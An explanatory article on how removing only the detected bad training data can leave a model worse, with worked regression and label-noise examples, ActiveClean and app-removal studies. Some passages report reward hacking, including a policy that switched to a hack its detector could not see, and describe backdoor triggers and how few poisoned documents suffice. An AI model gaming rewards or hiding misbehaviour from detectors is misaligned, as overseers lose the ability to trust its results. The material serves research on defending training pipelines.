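# When removing only the detected bad training data makes a model worse

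## What partial cleaning is, and three things "worse" can mean

In machine learning, data cleaning means searching a model's training data for examples that would teach it something its developer does not want, then deleting or correcting them. The search almost never finds them all. Cleaning is partial when the model is trained on data that still contains the bad examples the developer missed. Partial cleaning often helps, sometimes changes nothing, and in some documented cases leaves a model worse than no cleaning would have.

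An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average error over N examples:

R(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(z_N, θ)]

The loss ℓ(zᵢ, θ) measures how far the model's output is from what example zᵢ shows. A flawed example, meaning one that teaches something unwanted, has the same weight in the average loss as any other. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" moves the parameters slightly towards calling such animals dogs, but thousands of correctly labelled cats move them back, so an isolated mistake does little damage.

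The more closely flawed examples follow a single pattern, the fewer of them a model needs to learn it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small white patch in the corner of some training images and gave all of those images the same wrong label. The unflawed images have no such patch, so the patch never appears with a different label, and the model learns that the patch means that label. Such a planted association is called a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger.

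### Where developers clean

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text for that model and describes filtering for quality and safety. It lists possible tools against illegal content, including keyword rules, classifiers, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic scored every document for dangerous weapons information and deleted those above a threshold.

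Developers also clean datasets that somebody may have tampered with. Anyone can put text on the public web, and outside contractors often supply the smaller datasets used after pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning, in which attackers slip malicious documents into such data. Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. If annotators misread their guidelines and systematically confuse two classes, the model learns the same confusion. Goel and colleagues treat such mistakes and deliberate tampering as the same problem for the developer.

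Human judgements are a third kind of data that needs cleaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use them. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. They train a reward model on many such pairs to estimate, as a single number, how good people would find any answer. The language model they then want to improve is called the policy.

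In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many thousands of times, so the policy has many chances to exploit the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that exploitation of reward models was more pronounced when the preference labels contained errors. Developers can clean the preference pairs or work on the reward model itself, for instance by subtracting the reward it gives for length alone.

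On programming and mathematics tasks, the score often comes from an automatic test, with no reward model involved. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that passing a test is only a stand-in for working code. A policy can learn to pass without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The training data here are the policy's own attempts, and developers clean those too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model inspected submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received no reward. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 complete attempts that confirmed four hacks, all on the same task.

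### Detectors, and what they leave behind

A detector is whatever marks examples as flawed, whether a rule, a classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 training examples are flawed, and that a detector marks 1,300, of which 800 are flawed and 500 are sound. Its detection rate, which papers also call recall or α, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The 500 sound examples it marked are false positives. If the developer deletes everything the detector marked, 98,700 examples are left. The 200 flawed examples among them are the remaining flaws, and their share of the data has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%.

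In practice the developer sees only the 1,300. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) calls the apps that its detectors flag "candidates" because there is no record of why Google removed each app, and so no record of which labels are wrong. Researchers who plant the flaws themselves know all the numbers, which is why much of the evidence on partial cleaning comes from planted flaws.

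Many detectors return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for removal. A lower threshold removes more flawed examples but also more sound ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests an extreme version of this tradeoff, accepting many false positives to get a very high detection rate, and finds that even poor classifiers can then filter well if the developer can train a larger model. False positives don't necessarily cancel the benefit of filtering. In *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), deleting suspected label errors worked better than deleting examples at random, even though some of the suspected errors were probably sound examples.

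It also matters which 200 flaws the detector missed. If it missed them at random, they have roughly the same mix of types as the original thousand. If they all belong to one recognisable type, the detector has a blind spot that the detection rate alone doesn't show. A detector that catches 80% of flaws may catch 80% of every type, or all flaws of four types and none of a fifth type.

What the developer does with the marked examples changes the count as well. Take a task with only two possible labels:

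| Treatment of the 1,300 marked examples | Examples used | Flawed among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Delete them | 98,700 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Relabel them: switch every label | 100,000 | 700 | 0.7% |
| Repair them: check each one and correct it where needed | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

Automatic relabelling introduces errors into the 500 false positives, while deletion only removes them. Repair keeps them and adds 800 corrected examples, but it takes someone's time and assumes that the person checking makes no mistakes.

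Penalising, which is used in reinforcement learning, does not fit in the table because it keeps the marked attempt in training with a lower score. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same prompt. Suppose four attempts at a programming task all pass the tests and score 1: two honest solutions, one hack that the detector recognises and one that it misses. No attempt scores above the average, so nothing is reinforced. If the detected hack's score is changed to 0, the average drops to 0.75, and the update discourages that hack and reinforces the other three attempts, including the missed hack. Dropping the detected hack from the group instead would have left three equal scores, and nothing would have been reinforced.

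### Why some cleaning ought to be better than none

One would naturally expect cleaning to reduce harm in proportion to the share of flaws it removes. If the detector finds 80% of the flaws, removing them should eliminate about 80% of the harm, and even a poor detector should at worst waste effort. Let hᵢ be the harm that flawed example i does, and let H be the sum of all hᵢ. Removing a fraction α of the flaws then leaves (1 − α)H, provided that the missed flaws are on average as harmful as the found ones.

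Writing the harm as a sum assumes that each flawed example acts independently of the rest. Researchers make the same assumption when they estimate the effect of removing a group of examples from a model's training data by adding up the estimated effects of removing each one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption "rarely true". If two flawed examples are nearly identical, removing either one changes little because the model still learns the same thing from the other, but removing both may change a great deal. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that a group's total effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

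With backdoors, the harm can be far from proportional to the amount of bad data left in the training set. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. If an attacker planted 1,250 and a detector removed four fifths of them, 250 would still be in the data.

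The sum is also right only if every flaw pushes the model in the same harmful direction. Suppose that out of 100,000 temperature readings, 500 are ten degrees too high and 500 are ten degrees too low. The errors cancel, so the average is correct. A rule that deletes only the suspiciously hot readings removes half the flaws but leaves the average about 0.05 degrees too low.

A flawed example may also contain useful information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that removing toxic text from pretraining data leaves a model with a poorer representation of toxicity, which makes toxic output harder to suppress later.

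The proportional picture also assumes the number of remaining flaws is fixed. That is reasonable for a text corpus, where 200 missed documents stay 200. But in reinforcement learning, the policy generates the next batch of training data, so if a missed hack earns reward, the next batch may contain more of it.

### Three outcomes

To judge whether partial cleaning made a model worse, we need to compare models trained on the same data after no cleaning, partial cleaning and full cleaning. Full cleaning, which papers often call oracle filtering, is an ideal in which the developer deals with every flawed example. It is usually possible only when researchers planted the flaws. E denotes the amount of error or unwanted behaviour in each model.

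Partial cleaning can be worse than no cleaning, meaning E(partial) is greater than E(none). *ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which repairing two data points tilts a fitted line the wrong way. The paper treats "more cleaning should imply more accuracy" as a property that a method has to ensure, since it does not hold automatically.

Partial cleaning can also be no better than no cleaning, with E(partial) staying about equal to E(none) although E(full) is clearly lower. Goel and colleagues found a problem of this kind with the same proportions as in the count above. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, identifying 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining without them was not enough to remove the damage.

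In the remaining case, E(partial) is lower than E(none), but the flaws still present are harder to notice than the old ones, so the result is easy to mistake for plain success. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, penalised the one type of hack their detector could detect. This reduced hacking from most of the policy's attempts to about 26%, but the policy had switched to another type of hack, so a developer relying on that detector would have counted none.

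Recognising this outcome therefore requires a second measurement that doesn't rely on the detector used for cleaning. The usual benchmarks may not provide one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that when a developer removes one bias from a reward model, scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether the bias is gone or the policy will exploit a different one instead.

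Nearly every real effort falls short of full cleaning, but that alone doesn't make a model worse in any of these senses. With their chosen filter, Chen and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. About two thirds of the above-chance score remained, and some of that may come from ordinary science text that nobody would want to delete. Filtering still reduced the knowledge the developer wanted to remove, with no significant loss on the other tests. A gap between E(partial) and E(full) is a reason to want a better detector, but showing harm requires comparing E(partial) with E(none) or finding that flaws have become harder to see.

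Full cleaning also has limits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal) describes training in which the model's tendency to hack rose even though every outcome was labeled correctly.

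## Correcting some errors in a regression and in a two-class problem

The example in which repairing two points tilts a fitted line the wrong way comes from the opening of Krishnan and colleagues' paper on ActiveClean, a method for cleaning data while a model trains. In the example, an error has shifted all the points sideways by the same amount, so before the repair the fitted line is shifted too but has the right slope.

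### Five points, two repairs

The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers. Let the true points be (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5), so that the right line is y = x. A faulty instrument adds 10 to every x, and the dataset contains (11,1), (12,2), (13,3), (14,4) and (15,5). Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, minimises the squared vertical distances between line and points, which gives the slope

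b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The error adds 10 to x̄ as well as to each x, so the differences stay as they were and b = 10/10 = 1. The fitted line is y = x − 10. It has the right slope and sits 10 too low.

Now someone finds the last two records and repairs them correctly. The data become (11,1), (12,2), (13,3), (4,4) and (5,5), with x̄ = 9 and ȳ = 3:

- numerator: (2)(−2) + (3)(−1) + (4)(0) + (−5)(1) + (−4)(2) = −20
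- denominator: 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 16 = 70
- slope: −20/70 = −2/7, about −0.29

The line now falls as x rises, although y rises with x among the three unrepaired points and also between the two repaired ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Here the repair created the groups. The unrepaired points average (12, 2) and the repaired ones (4.5, 4.5), and the line mostly follows the drop between those averages. The trends within the groups contribute +2.5 to the slope's numerator of −20, and the gap between the groups contributes −22.5.

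If the analyst deletes the same two records instead of repairing them, (11,1), (12,2) and (13,3) remain and the slope is still 1. Every remaining record is flawed, compared with three in five after the repair, yet deletion gives the better slope. The share of flawed records, which seemed a natural measure of progress, is therefore misleading for anyone who cares about the slope.

More repairs don't help until the very last one:

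| Records repaired, starting from the largest | Slope | Root-mean-square error on correct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square error when the line predicts y from the correct inputs 1 to 5. The uncleaned line is 10 too low everywhere. After two repairs the line is y = 39/7 − 2x/7, which misses the five true values by about 4.3, 3.0, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.9, for an error of 2.5. By this measure the repairs removed three quarters of the error, while deletion would have removed none. The repaired data are therefore better for predicting y, although predicting 3 for every x would do better still, with an error of 1.4. The uncleaned data are better for learning how y responds to x, because the line fitted to them has the correct slope.

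Even that depends on where the inputs come from. If the faulty instrument also supplies the inputs when the model is in use, the line fitted to the uncleaned data has an error of 0, and the two repairs raise it to about 2.1. Krishnan and colleagues state in their technical report that they assume the data will be clean when the model is in use.

Correcting errors can also help by one measure and not by another in health surveys, where people misreport their height and weight. *The usefulness of "corrected" body mass index vs. self-reported body mass index* tested equations for adjusting the reported figures. It found that every correction improved estimates for the whole population. In models relating body mass to disease, none of the corrections consistently brought the coefficients closer to those from measured values, and sometimes the uncorrected reports did better. Other Canadian studies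 found a consistent improvement from one type of correction. The five-point example is similar only in that the verdict depends on the measure, because it corrects two records perfectly, whereas these equations adjust everyone's figures imperfectly.

### Which records, and how large an error

One might suspect that the example works only because the repairs went to the two largest values. Repairing the two smallest gives a slope of 4/19, about 0.21, which at least has the right sign. But choosing at random is no cure. Take a large dataset in which the true x takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, so its variance is 2, and repair a random share f of the records. The remaining errors are 10 for some records and 0 for others, which adds 100f(1 − f) to the variance of x without adding anything related to y. The slope becomes

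b = 2 / (2 + 100f(1 − f))

The slope is 0.08 with 40% of records repaired, and still only 0.67 with 99% repaired. These results depend heavily on the size of the shift. If the instrument had added 0.5 instead of 10, the slope at 40% repaired would be 0.97, and the error would go unnoticed.

The uncleaned slope was right because every record had the same error. When only a minority of records are wrong, repair brings them into line with the rest and improves the model, as expected. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a regression on values that software had extracted from scientific papers. On a logarithmic scale, the model's average error was 0.132 with no wrong values and 0.175 with 15% wrong values and no cleaning. Cleaning that repaired values off by a power of ten lowered it to 0.136. When there were no wrong values, the detector still flagged 4.5% of the records, and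 deleting them raised the average error slightly, from 0.132 to 0.139.

Deletion is also not safer in general. It preserved the slope above because the three surviving points lay on a line parallel to the true one. In the technical report's data on 193 countries, smaller countries were more likely to have outdated import figures, so deleting the outdated records would leave mostly large countries. Krishnan and colleagues also corrupted 5% of the examples in two standard datasets. Discarding the bad examples worked relatively well when the errors were random and looked unusual, but repairing all of them was more reliable across random and systematic errors.

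Repair has to supply the right value, and automatic repair often guesses. A common guess for a missing entry is the column's average or median. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) looked for damaging patterns of missing entries and found that the median did worse than the average in all its experiments. In a yes/no column, a few well-chosen gaps can switch the median from 1 to 0, so every gap gets the wrong value, while the average moves by no more than the share of missing entries.

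A model can handle a mixture of repaired and unrepaired data if each record is marked as one or the other. If the five-point regression has a second input u, equal to 1 for unrepaired records and 0 for repaired ones, then y = x − 10u fits all five points exactly. *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) reports a similar result for image generators trained with a method designed for noisy images. At one level of noise, a dataset with 10% clean and 90% noisy images gave far better results than either the clean images alone or noisy images alone. Developers who clean data with an imperfect detector usually don't know which flawed records remain, because the detector missed them.

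Training on only the repaired records also avoids the mixture. In the example, the two repaired points give y = x exactly, but only because the true points have no scatter. If the repaired y values had been 4.5 and 4.3, the line through them would have sloped down. The third panel of the picture in Krishnan and colleagues' paper shows that a line fitted to a small, entirely clean sample can be as wrong as one fitted to the mixture. The danger grows with the number of inputs, because the model then needs more examples.

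### Label errors that cancel

Wrong labels can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose a model has to classify inputs as positive or negative, and many are ambiguous. Let η be the true probability that a given input is positive. The model makes the fewest mistakes if it answers "positive" whenever η is above 0.5.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens to this rule when labels flip at random, with a chance that depends only on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a positive example gets a negative label, and ρ₋ the chance that a negative example gets a positive label. Among inputs with true probability η, the share of positive labels is

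η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η

A model with enough data learns η̃ and answers "positive" when it exceeds 0.5. Solving for η gives the threshold that the model in effect applies to the true probability:

η > (0.5 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With 30% of labels flipped in each direction, the threshold is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is the correct value. The best rule is unchanged because the two kinds of error cancel at the point where the decision changes. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, note that this holds whenever the two rates are equal, so you don't need to know what they are. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates the corresponding result for any number of classes, assuming unlimited data and a suitable loss function.

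Now a developer finds every positive example with a negative label and corrects it. This sets ρ₊ to 0 and leaves ρ₋ at 0.3, so the threshold moves to 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. Suppose 30 of 100 similar inputs are truly positive. Before the correction, 21 of the 30 positives and 21 of the 70 negatives had positive labels. Only 42 of the 100 labels were positive, so the model predicted "negative" and was right 70 times. After the correction, 30 + 21 = 51 labels are positive, so the model predicts "positive" and is wrong 70 times.

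If the developer deletes the nine mislabelled positives instead, 42 of the remaining 91 labels are positive and the answer stays "negative". For a general η, deletion leaves a share 1 − 0.3η of the examples, and 0.3 + 0.4η of the original number have positive labels. Those are the majority when

2(0.3 + 0.4η) > 1 − 0.3η, which means 1.1η > 0.4

The threshold is therefore 0.4/1.1, about 0.36. Deletion does less damage than correction because it only removes a negative label, while correction also adds a positive one. Deleting all the detected errors moves the threshold exactly as far as correcting half of them.

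How much this costs depends on how many inputs have a true probability between the new threshold and 0.5. If η takes all values from 0 to 1 equally often, even the best rule is wrong 25% of the time, and a threshold t below 0.5 adds (0.5 − t)²:

| Treatment | Labels still wrong | Threshold | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.50 | 25.0% |
| Correct the mislabelled positives | 15% | 0.29 | 29.6% |
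| Delete the mislabelled positives | 17.6% | 0.36 | 26.9% |
| Correct both directions | 0% | 0.50 | 25.0% |

Halving the number of wrong labels made the model worse. But the one-sided correction does almost no harm if nearly every input is clearly positive or clearly negative, because hardly any inputs then lie in the affected range. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that, in general, label noise leaves the best rule unchanged if the most likely class remains the most common label for every input. The one-sided correction breaks that condition for inputs whose probability of being positive is between 0.29 and 0.5.

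The calculation also assumes unlimited data. The share of positive labels ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 before the correction and from 0.3 to 1 afterwards, which makes the pattern easier to detect in a small sample. For a developer with few examples, this benefit might outweigh the harm from the shifted threshold.

Real label errors are seldom so evenly balanced. When Krishnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horror films from comedies, horror films were more likely to have wrong tags, and the model was biased towards comedy. Suppose that 30% of positives and 10% of negatives have flipped labels. The threshold starts at 0.4/0.6, about 0.67. Correcting all the mislabelled positives moves it to 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, which is much closer to 0.5, so the same partial cleaning helps here. Whether it helps depends on whether the errors it removes were offsetting others. Errors can also offset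 each other in human judgements, when some mistakes favour long answers and others favour short ones.

As with the regression, some measures show no harm. After either correction or deletion, η̃ still rises with η, so the model still ranks inputs in the right order. A developer who checks only ranking quality, usually measured by AUC (the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative), would see nothing wrong. Menon and colleagues prove that this type of label corruption doesn't change the best ranking. It also doesn't change the best rule for balanced error (the average of the two classes' error rates), provided that the threshold on the model's output equals the share of positive labels in the data.

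Someone who knows the flip rates can repair the threshold without finding any more errors. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right threshold for η̃ is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. After the one-sided correction this is 0.65, and η̃ = 0.3 + 0.7η exceeds 0.65 exactly when η exceeds 0.5. Weighting mistakes on negative labels by 0.65 and mistakes on positive labels by 0.35 during training has the same effect.

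But the rates are usually unknown. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most such problems the noisy labels alone don't determine the best rule. Menon and colleagues show that when some inputs are certainly positive and others certainly negative, the lowest and highest values of η̃ give both rates, because they equal ρ₋ and 1 − ρ₊.

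### Sampling and gradual updates

ActiveClean avoids the mixture by never retraining on it. The method starts from the model trained on the uncleaned data. In each round it picks a small batch of uncleaned records, 50 by default, and a person cleans them. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters θ change, using clean records only, and takes a small step the opposite way:

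θ_new = θ − γ × [(D/N) × g_S + (C/N) × g_C]

Here γ is the step size, N is the number of records, C is the number already clean and D is the number not yet cleaned. g_C is the average gradient over the clean records, and g_S estimates the gradient for all D uncleaned records from the newly cleaned batch. In the five-point example, the starting line y = x − 10 predicts −6 and −5 for the two repaired records, whose true values are 4 and 5. Both predictions are 10 too low, so the step raises the line. It doesn't use the values of the three unrepaired points.

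The method weights each sampled record by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the batch represents the uncleaned records fairly. A record half as likely to be picked counts double. This keeps the estimate right on average even when the method favours records that look flawed or would change the model most. Every record must have some chance of selection, though, and a detector can break this condition. ActiveClean's optional rule-based detector treats every record that satisfies all the rules as clean, so a flaw that no rule covers enters g_C. A second detector learns from the records already cleaned. When about half the simulated corruption was random, using this detector was no better than using none, because it passed some flawed records as clean.

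If the gradient estimates are right on average, the expected distance from the fully cleaned model has an upper bound proportional to σ²/√(bT), where b is the batch size, T the number of rounds and σ² the variance of the estimates. Cleaning four times as many records halves the bound. The bound only covers the average, so an unlucky batch can still make the model worse. In the film experiment, after cleaning only 50 of roughly 400,000 records, some methods produced models less accurate than the uncleaned one, though the differences between methods at that point were not statistically significant.

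The best-known test used *Dollars for Docs*, a database of drug and device companies' payments to doctors from the news organisation ProPublica, to predict which payments broke the declared research rules. Nearly 40,000 of about 250,000 records had inconsistencies. These were far from random, because large companies appeared under several names ("Pfizer", "Pfizer Inc.") and were also more likely to make disallowed payments. A classifier trained on the raw data found 66% of the disallowed payments, and one trained on fully cleaned data found 97%. With ActiveClean, the classifier found 80% after cleaning fewer than 4,000 records (less than 1.6% of the total) and 92% after cleaning 10,000.

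Krishnan and colleagues also tried the usual procedure of cleaning a random sample, putting it back and retraining on everything. On the real datasets they found it "almost completely ineffective" compared with the other methods, as one would expect when the repaired records are a small fraction of the data. On simulated errors it gave reasonable results, but more slowly than ActiveClean. The reversed slope in their opening figure shows that partial cleaning can be worse than none, but in their experiments it mostly changed little or helped slowly.

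The guarantee covers models with a convex loss, such as linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. Stepping downhill on a convex loss leads to its lowest point. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the procedure may settle in a local minimum near the uncleaned model. Even for convex losses, the guarantee covers only how close the result is to the model that full cleaning would give, not its errors on new data. *A Survey on Data Cleaning Methods for Improved Machine Learning Model Performance* (2021) also lists a practical drawback: the user has to supply the model, its gradient and a rule for when to stop.

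## Deleting suspected label errors from a classifier's training set

ActiveClean has a person check each record before changing it. This is often too expensive with hundreds of thousands of records, so developers use a detector to flag suspicious labels, then delete or switch them without checking. This can make the model worse, both by removing good examples and by leaving errors in.

### Apps that disappear from Google Play

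Some apps disappear from Google Play because Google removes them for breaking its rules, others because their developers withdraw them. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Deborah Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used data on 870,514 apps, each observed twice. Apps that were missing the second time are labeled "removed", and the rest "stable". A model trained on these labels is meant to predict which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules, so apps withdrawn by their developers are mislabeled, as are spam apps that Google hasn't caught yet.

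The researchers ran three detectors:

- Isolation Forest marks apps that look unusual among apps with the same label.
- Neighborhood Disagreement marks an app if most of the five apps most similar to it have the opposite label.
- Prediction Inconsistency marks an app if its label differs from the prediction of a logistic regression, a simple model, trained on other apps.

All three lists included the same 7,598 apps, and 392,954 apps (45%) were on at least one list. The researchers deleted the marked apps from a training set of 609,359, retrained their main model and tested it on 261,155 other apps. They measured AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen removed app gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one (guessing gives 0.5). Without cleaning, the model scored 0.7927.

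| Apps deleted from the training set | Number | Share of training set | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.9% | −0.0003 |
| Isolation Forest's list | 30,430 | 5.0% | −0.0018 |
| Neighborhood Disagreement's list | 162,690 | 26.7% | −0.0048 |
| Prediction Inconsistency's list | 185,451 | 30.4% | −0.0232 |
| Marked by at least one detector | 275,254 | 45.2% | −0.0218 |

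None of the deletions improved the classifier. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give two reasons. The apps that all three detectors marked are too few for their removal to affect an average over the whole test set. The longer lists include difficult apps that help the model learn the boundary between the classes, so losing them hurts the model more than removing the wrong labels helps it.

The number of deleted apps can't explain the loss by itself. Prediction Inconsistency's list is 14% longer than Neighborhood Disagreement's, but deleting it caused almost five times the loss. The task also needs surprisingly little data. In another version of the experiment, the researchers combined 11 models trained on balanced samples. Samples of 100,000 apps gave an AUC of 0.7941, and samples of 2,000 gave 0.7742. When the researchers deleted Prediction Inconsistency's list first, samples of 100,000 gave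 0.7689, which is lower than the result from samples one fiftieth the size without the deletion.

The detector's method probably explains much of the damage. After every example it flags is deleted, all the remaining labels agree with the logistic regression, so the more flexible main model can learn little except to imitate the simpler one. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar apps disappeared from the store, and 95 of 100 in another group. The logistic regression predicts "removed" for both groups, so the detector flags the 40 stable apps in the first and the 5 in the second. After deletion, both groups consist entirely of removed apps, and the main model can't learn that the second is riskier. The 40 stable apps may all have been labeled correctly, even though most apps like them disappeared.

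This would mainly damage the ranking, which AUC measures. The other results are consistent with that, since the model's yes-or-no decisions at its usual cut-off were about as good as before. Precision (the share of predicted removals that were real) fell from 77% to 73%, while recall (the share of real removals that the model found) rose from 71% to 75%.

### What a noisy test set can hide

Some of the marked labels may still be wrong. A model trained only on apps marked by all three detectors had an AUC of 0.2518, so it ranked apps mostly backwards. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic mislabelling, though not as proof that any single app is mislabelled. But two of the detectors mark apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps alone would tend to learn the reverse pattern even if every label were correct.

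A comparison with two malware scanners gives more independent evidence. Among removed apps that both scanners most strongly confirmed as malicious, apps marked by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected. This would happen if many of the apps marked by all three had been withdrawn voluntarily. However, Google also removes apps for violations that a malware scanner wouldn't detect, such as spam.

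The test labels come from the same two observations as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of error. If test errors were random, their effect would be easy to work out. Let a be the share of wrong labels among test apps labelled "removed", and b the share among those labelled "stable". AUC compares pairs of apps. If one label in a pair is wrong, both apps really belong to the same class and the comparison is a coin toss. If both are wrong, the pair counts backwards. Together this gives

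measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If 10% of the test labels in each class were wrong, a true gain of 0.010 would appear as 0.008. Random errors in the test labels can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss.

Label errors that follow a pattern can make a model trained on uncleaned data score better than it should. If abandoned spam apps regularly stay in the store, the model learns to call them stable and is marked correct because the test labels contain the same error. A model that recognised them as violations would score lower. The drop of 0.0232 therefore shows that the model became worse at predicting which apps disappear, but not necessarily at predicting which ones break the rules. The drop of 0.0003 could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They conclude that a fair test would need test labels checked by hand.

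*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* measures this effect using artificial data with known true values. When 15% of the values were wrong, cleaning reduced the model's error by 22%, measured against the true values. Measured against uncleaned test records, the reduction appeared to be only 16%.

### When the detector is mostly right

In those artificial data, partial cleaning worked well. Each dataset had about 1,300 reported measurements of 400 imaginary materials, over half of which had only one report. The detector combined limits on plausible values, an equation linking related quantities, agreement between reports, and a model's predictions. When 15% of the values were wrong, it found 81% of them, and 85% of the values it marked were wrong. It caught roughly 160 wrong values, missed 35 and marked 30 correct ones by mistake. Cleaning recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost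 to the wrong values.

This task was easier than the Google Play problem for two reasons. First, many of the errors were huge. Under the usual squared loss, a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 counts about as much as 5,000 correct records, so removing a few such values helps a lot. Second, the researchers could repair many errors, because a value that is off by a power of ten indicates what the correction should be. Their rule brought 92% of the values it changed this way close to the truth. An app's label doesn't indicate whether it needs correcting, and when Dobles Montalvan and colleagues switched the labels of the apps marked by all three detectors, AUC went from 0.7941 to 0.7935.

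The same detector did worse when the data contained fewer errors. At 5% errors, only 55% of the values it marked were wrong. With no errors, every value it marked was correct, and the model was slightly less accurate than after cleaning data with 15% errors. One likely reason is that the model-based check compares each record's prediction error with the typical prediction error, so it always marks the records that fit worst. It marked 4.5% of the correct records when there were no errors, but only 2.5% when there were 15% errors.

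With 15% errors in the training data, giving suspicious records less weight instead of deleting them produced an average error of 0.140, almost as low as the 0.136 from cleaning. The researchers consider this safer when exceptional values matter, as in a search for unusual materials. In their real measurements, the model-based check flagged 20 of 232 records, about half of which were legitimate.

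### How often cleaning helps

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) compared cleaned and uncleaned data across 14 datasets and seven types of model. They repeated each comparison on 20 random splits and counted only statistically significant differences. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) extended the CleanML software to five datasets about people, covering income, credit and heart disease, and evaluated 26,400 models.

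| Study | What the researchers cleaned | Accuracy improved | No clear change | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Wrong labels, training data only | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Li and colleagues | Duplicate records | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| Li and colleagues | Outliers (unusually high or low values) | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Guha and colleagues | Wrong labels | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| Guha and colleagues | Outliers | 22% | 30% | 48% |

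The table's first row covers only the tests in which CleanML cleaned the training labels. CleanML's overall result for wrong labels is better, with 47% of tests improving and 15% getting worse, but half of those tests kept the same model and cleaned the test data, which changes measured accuracy directly. Even in the first-row tests, CleanML evaluated both models on test labels cleaned by the same detector, which if anything should favour the model trained on cleaned data.

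Only one CleanML dataset, Clothing, had real rather than artificial label errors. Cleaning it lowered accuracy in 9 of 14 tests and raised it in 3. A model trained on hand-corrected Clothing labels beat the best model from automatic cleaning, so the errors were worth fixing, but the detector and its automatic corrections weren't good enough. False positives also explain the poor results for duplicates. Li and colleagues inspected the records marked as duplicates and found that many weren't. The more aggressive of their two detectors lowered accuracy in 34% of tests, compared with 11% for the other.

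Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, recommend cleaning data specifically to improve accuracy. In one version of this, the CleanML researchers chose the cleaning method and model that did best on held-out data. Cleaning outliers then did no harm in any test, but removing duplicates still lowered accuracy in three of eight.

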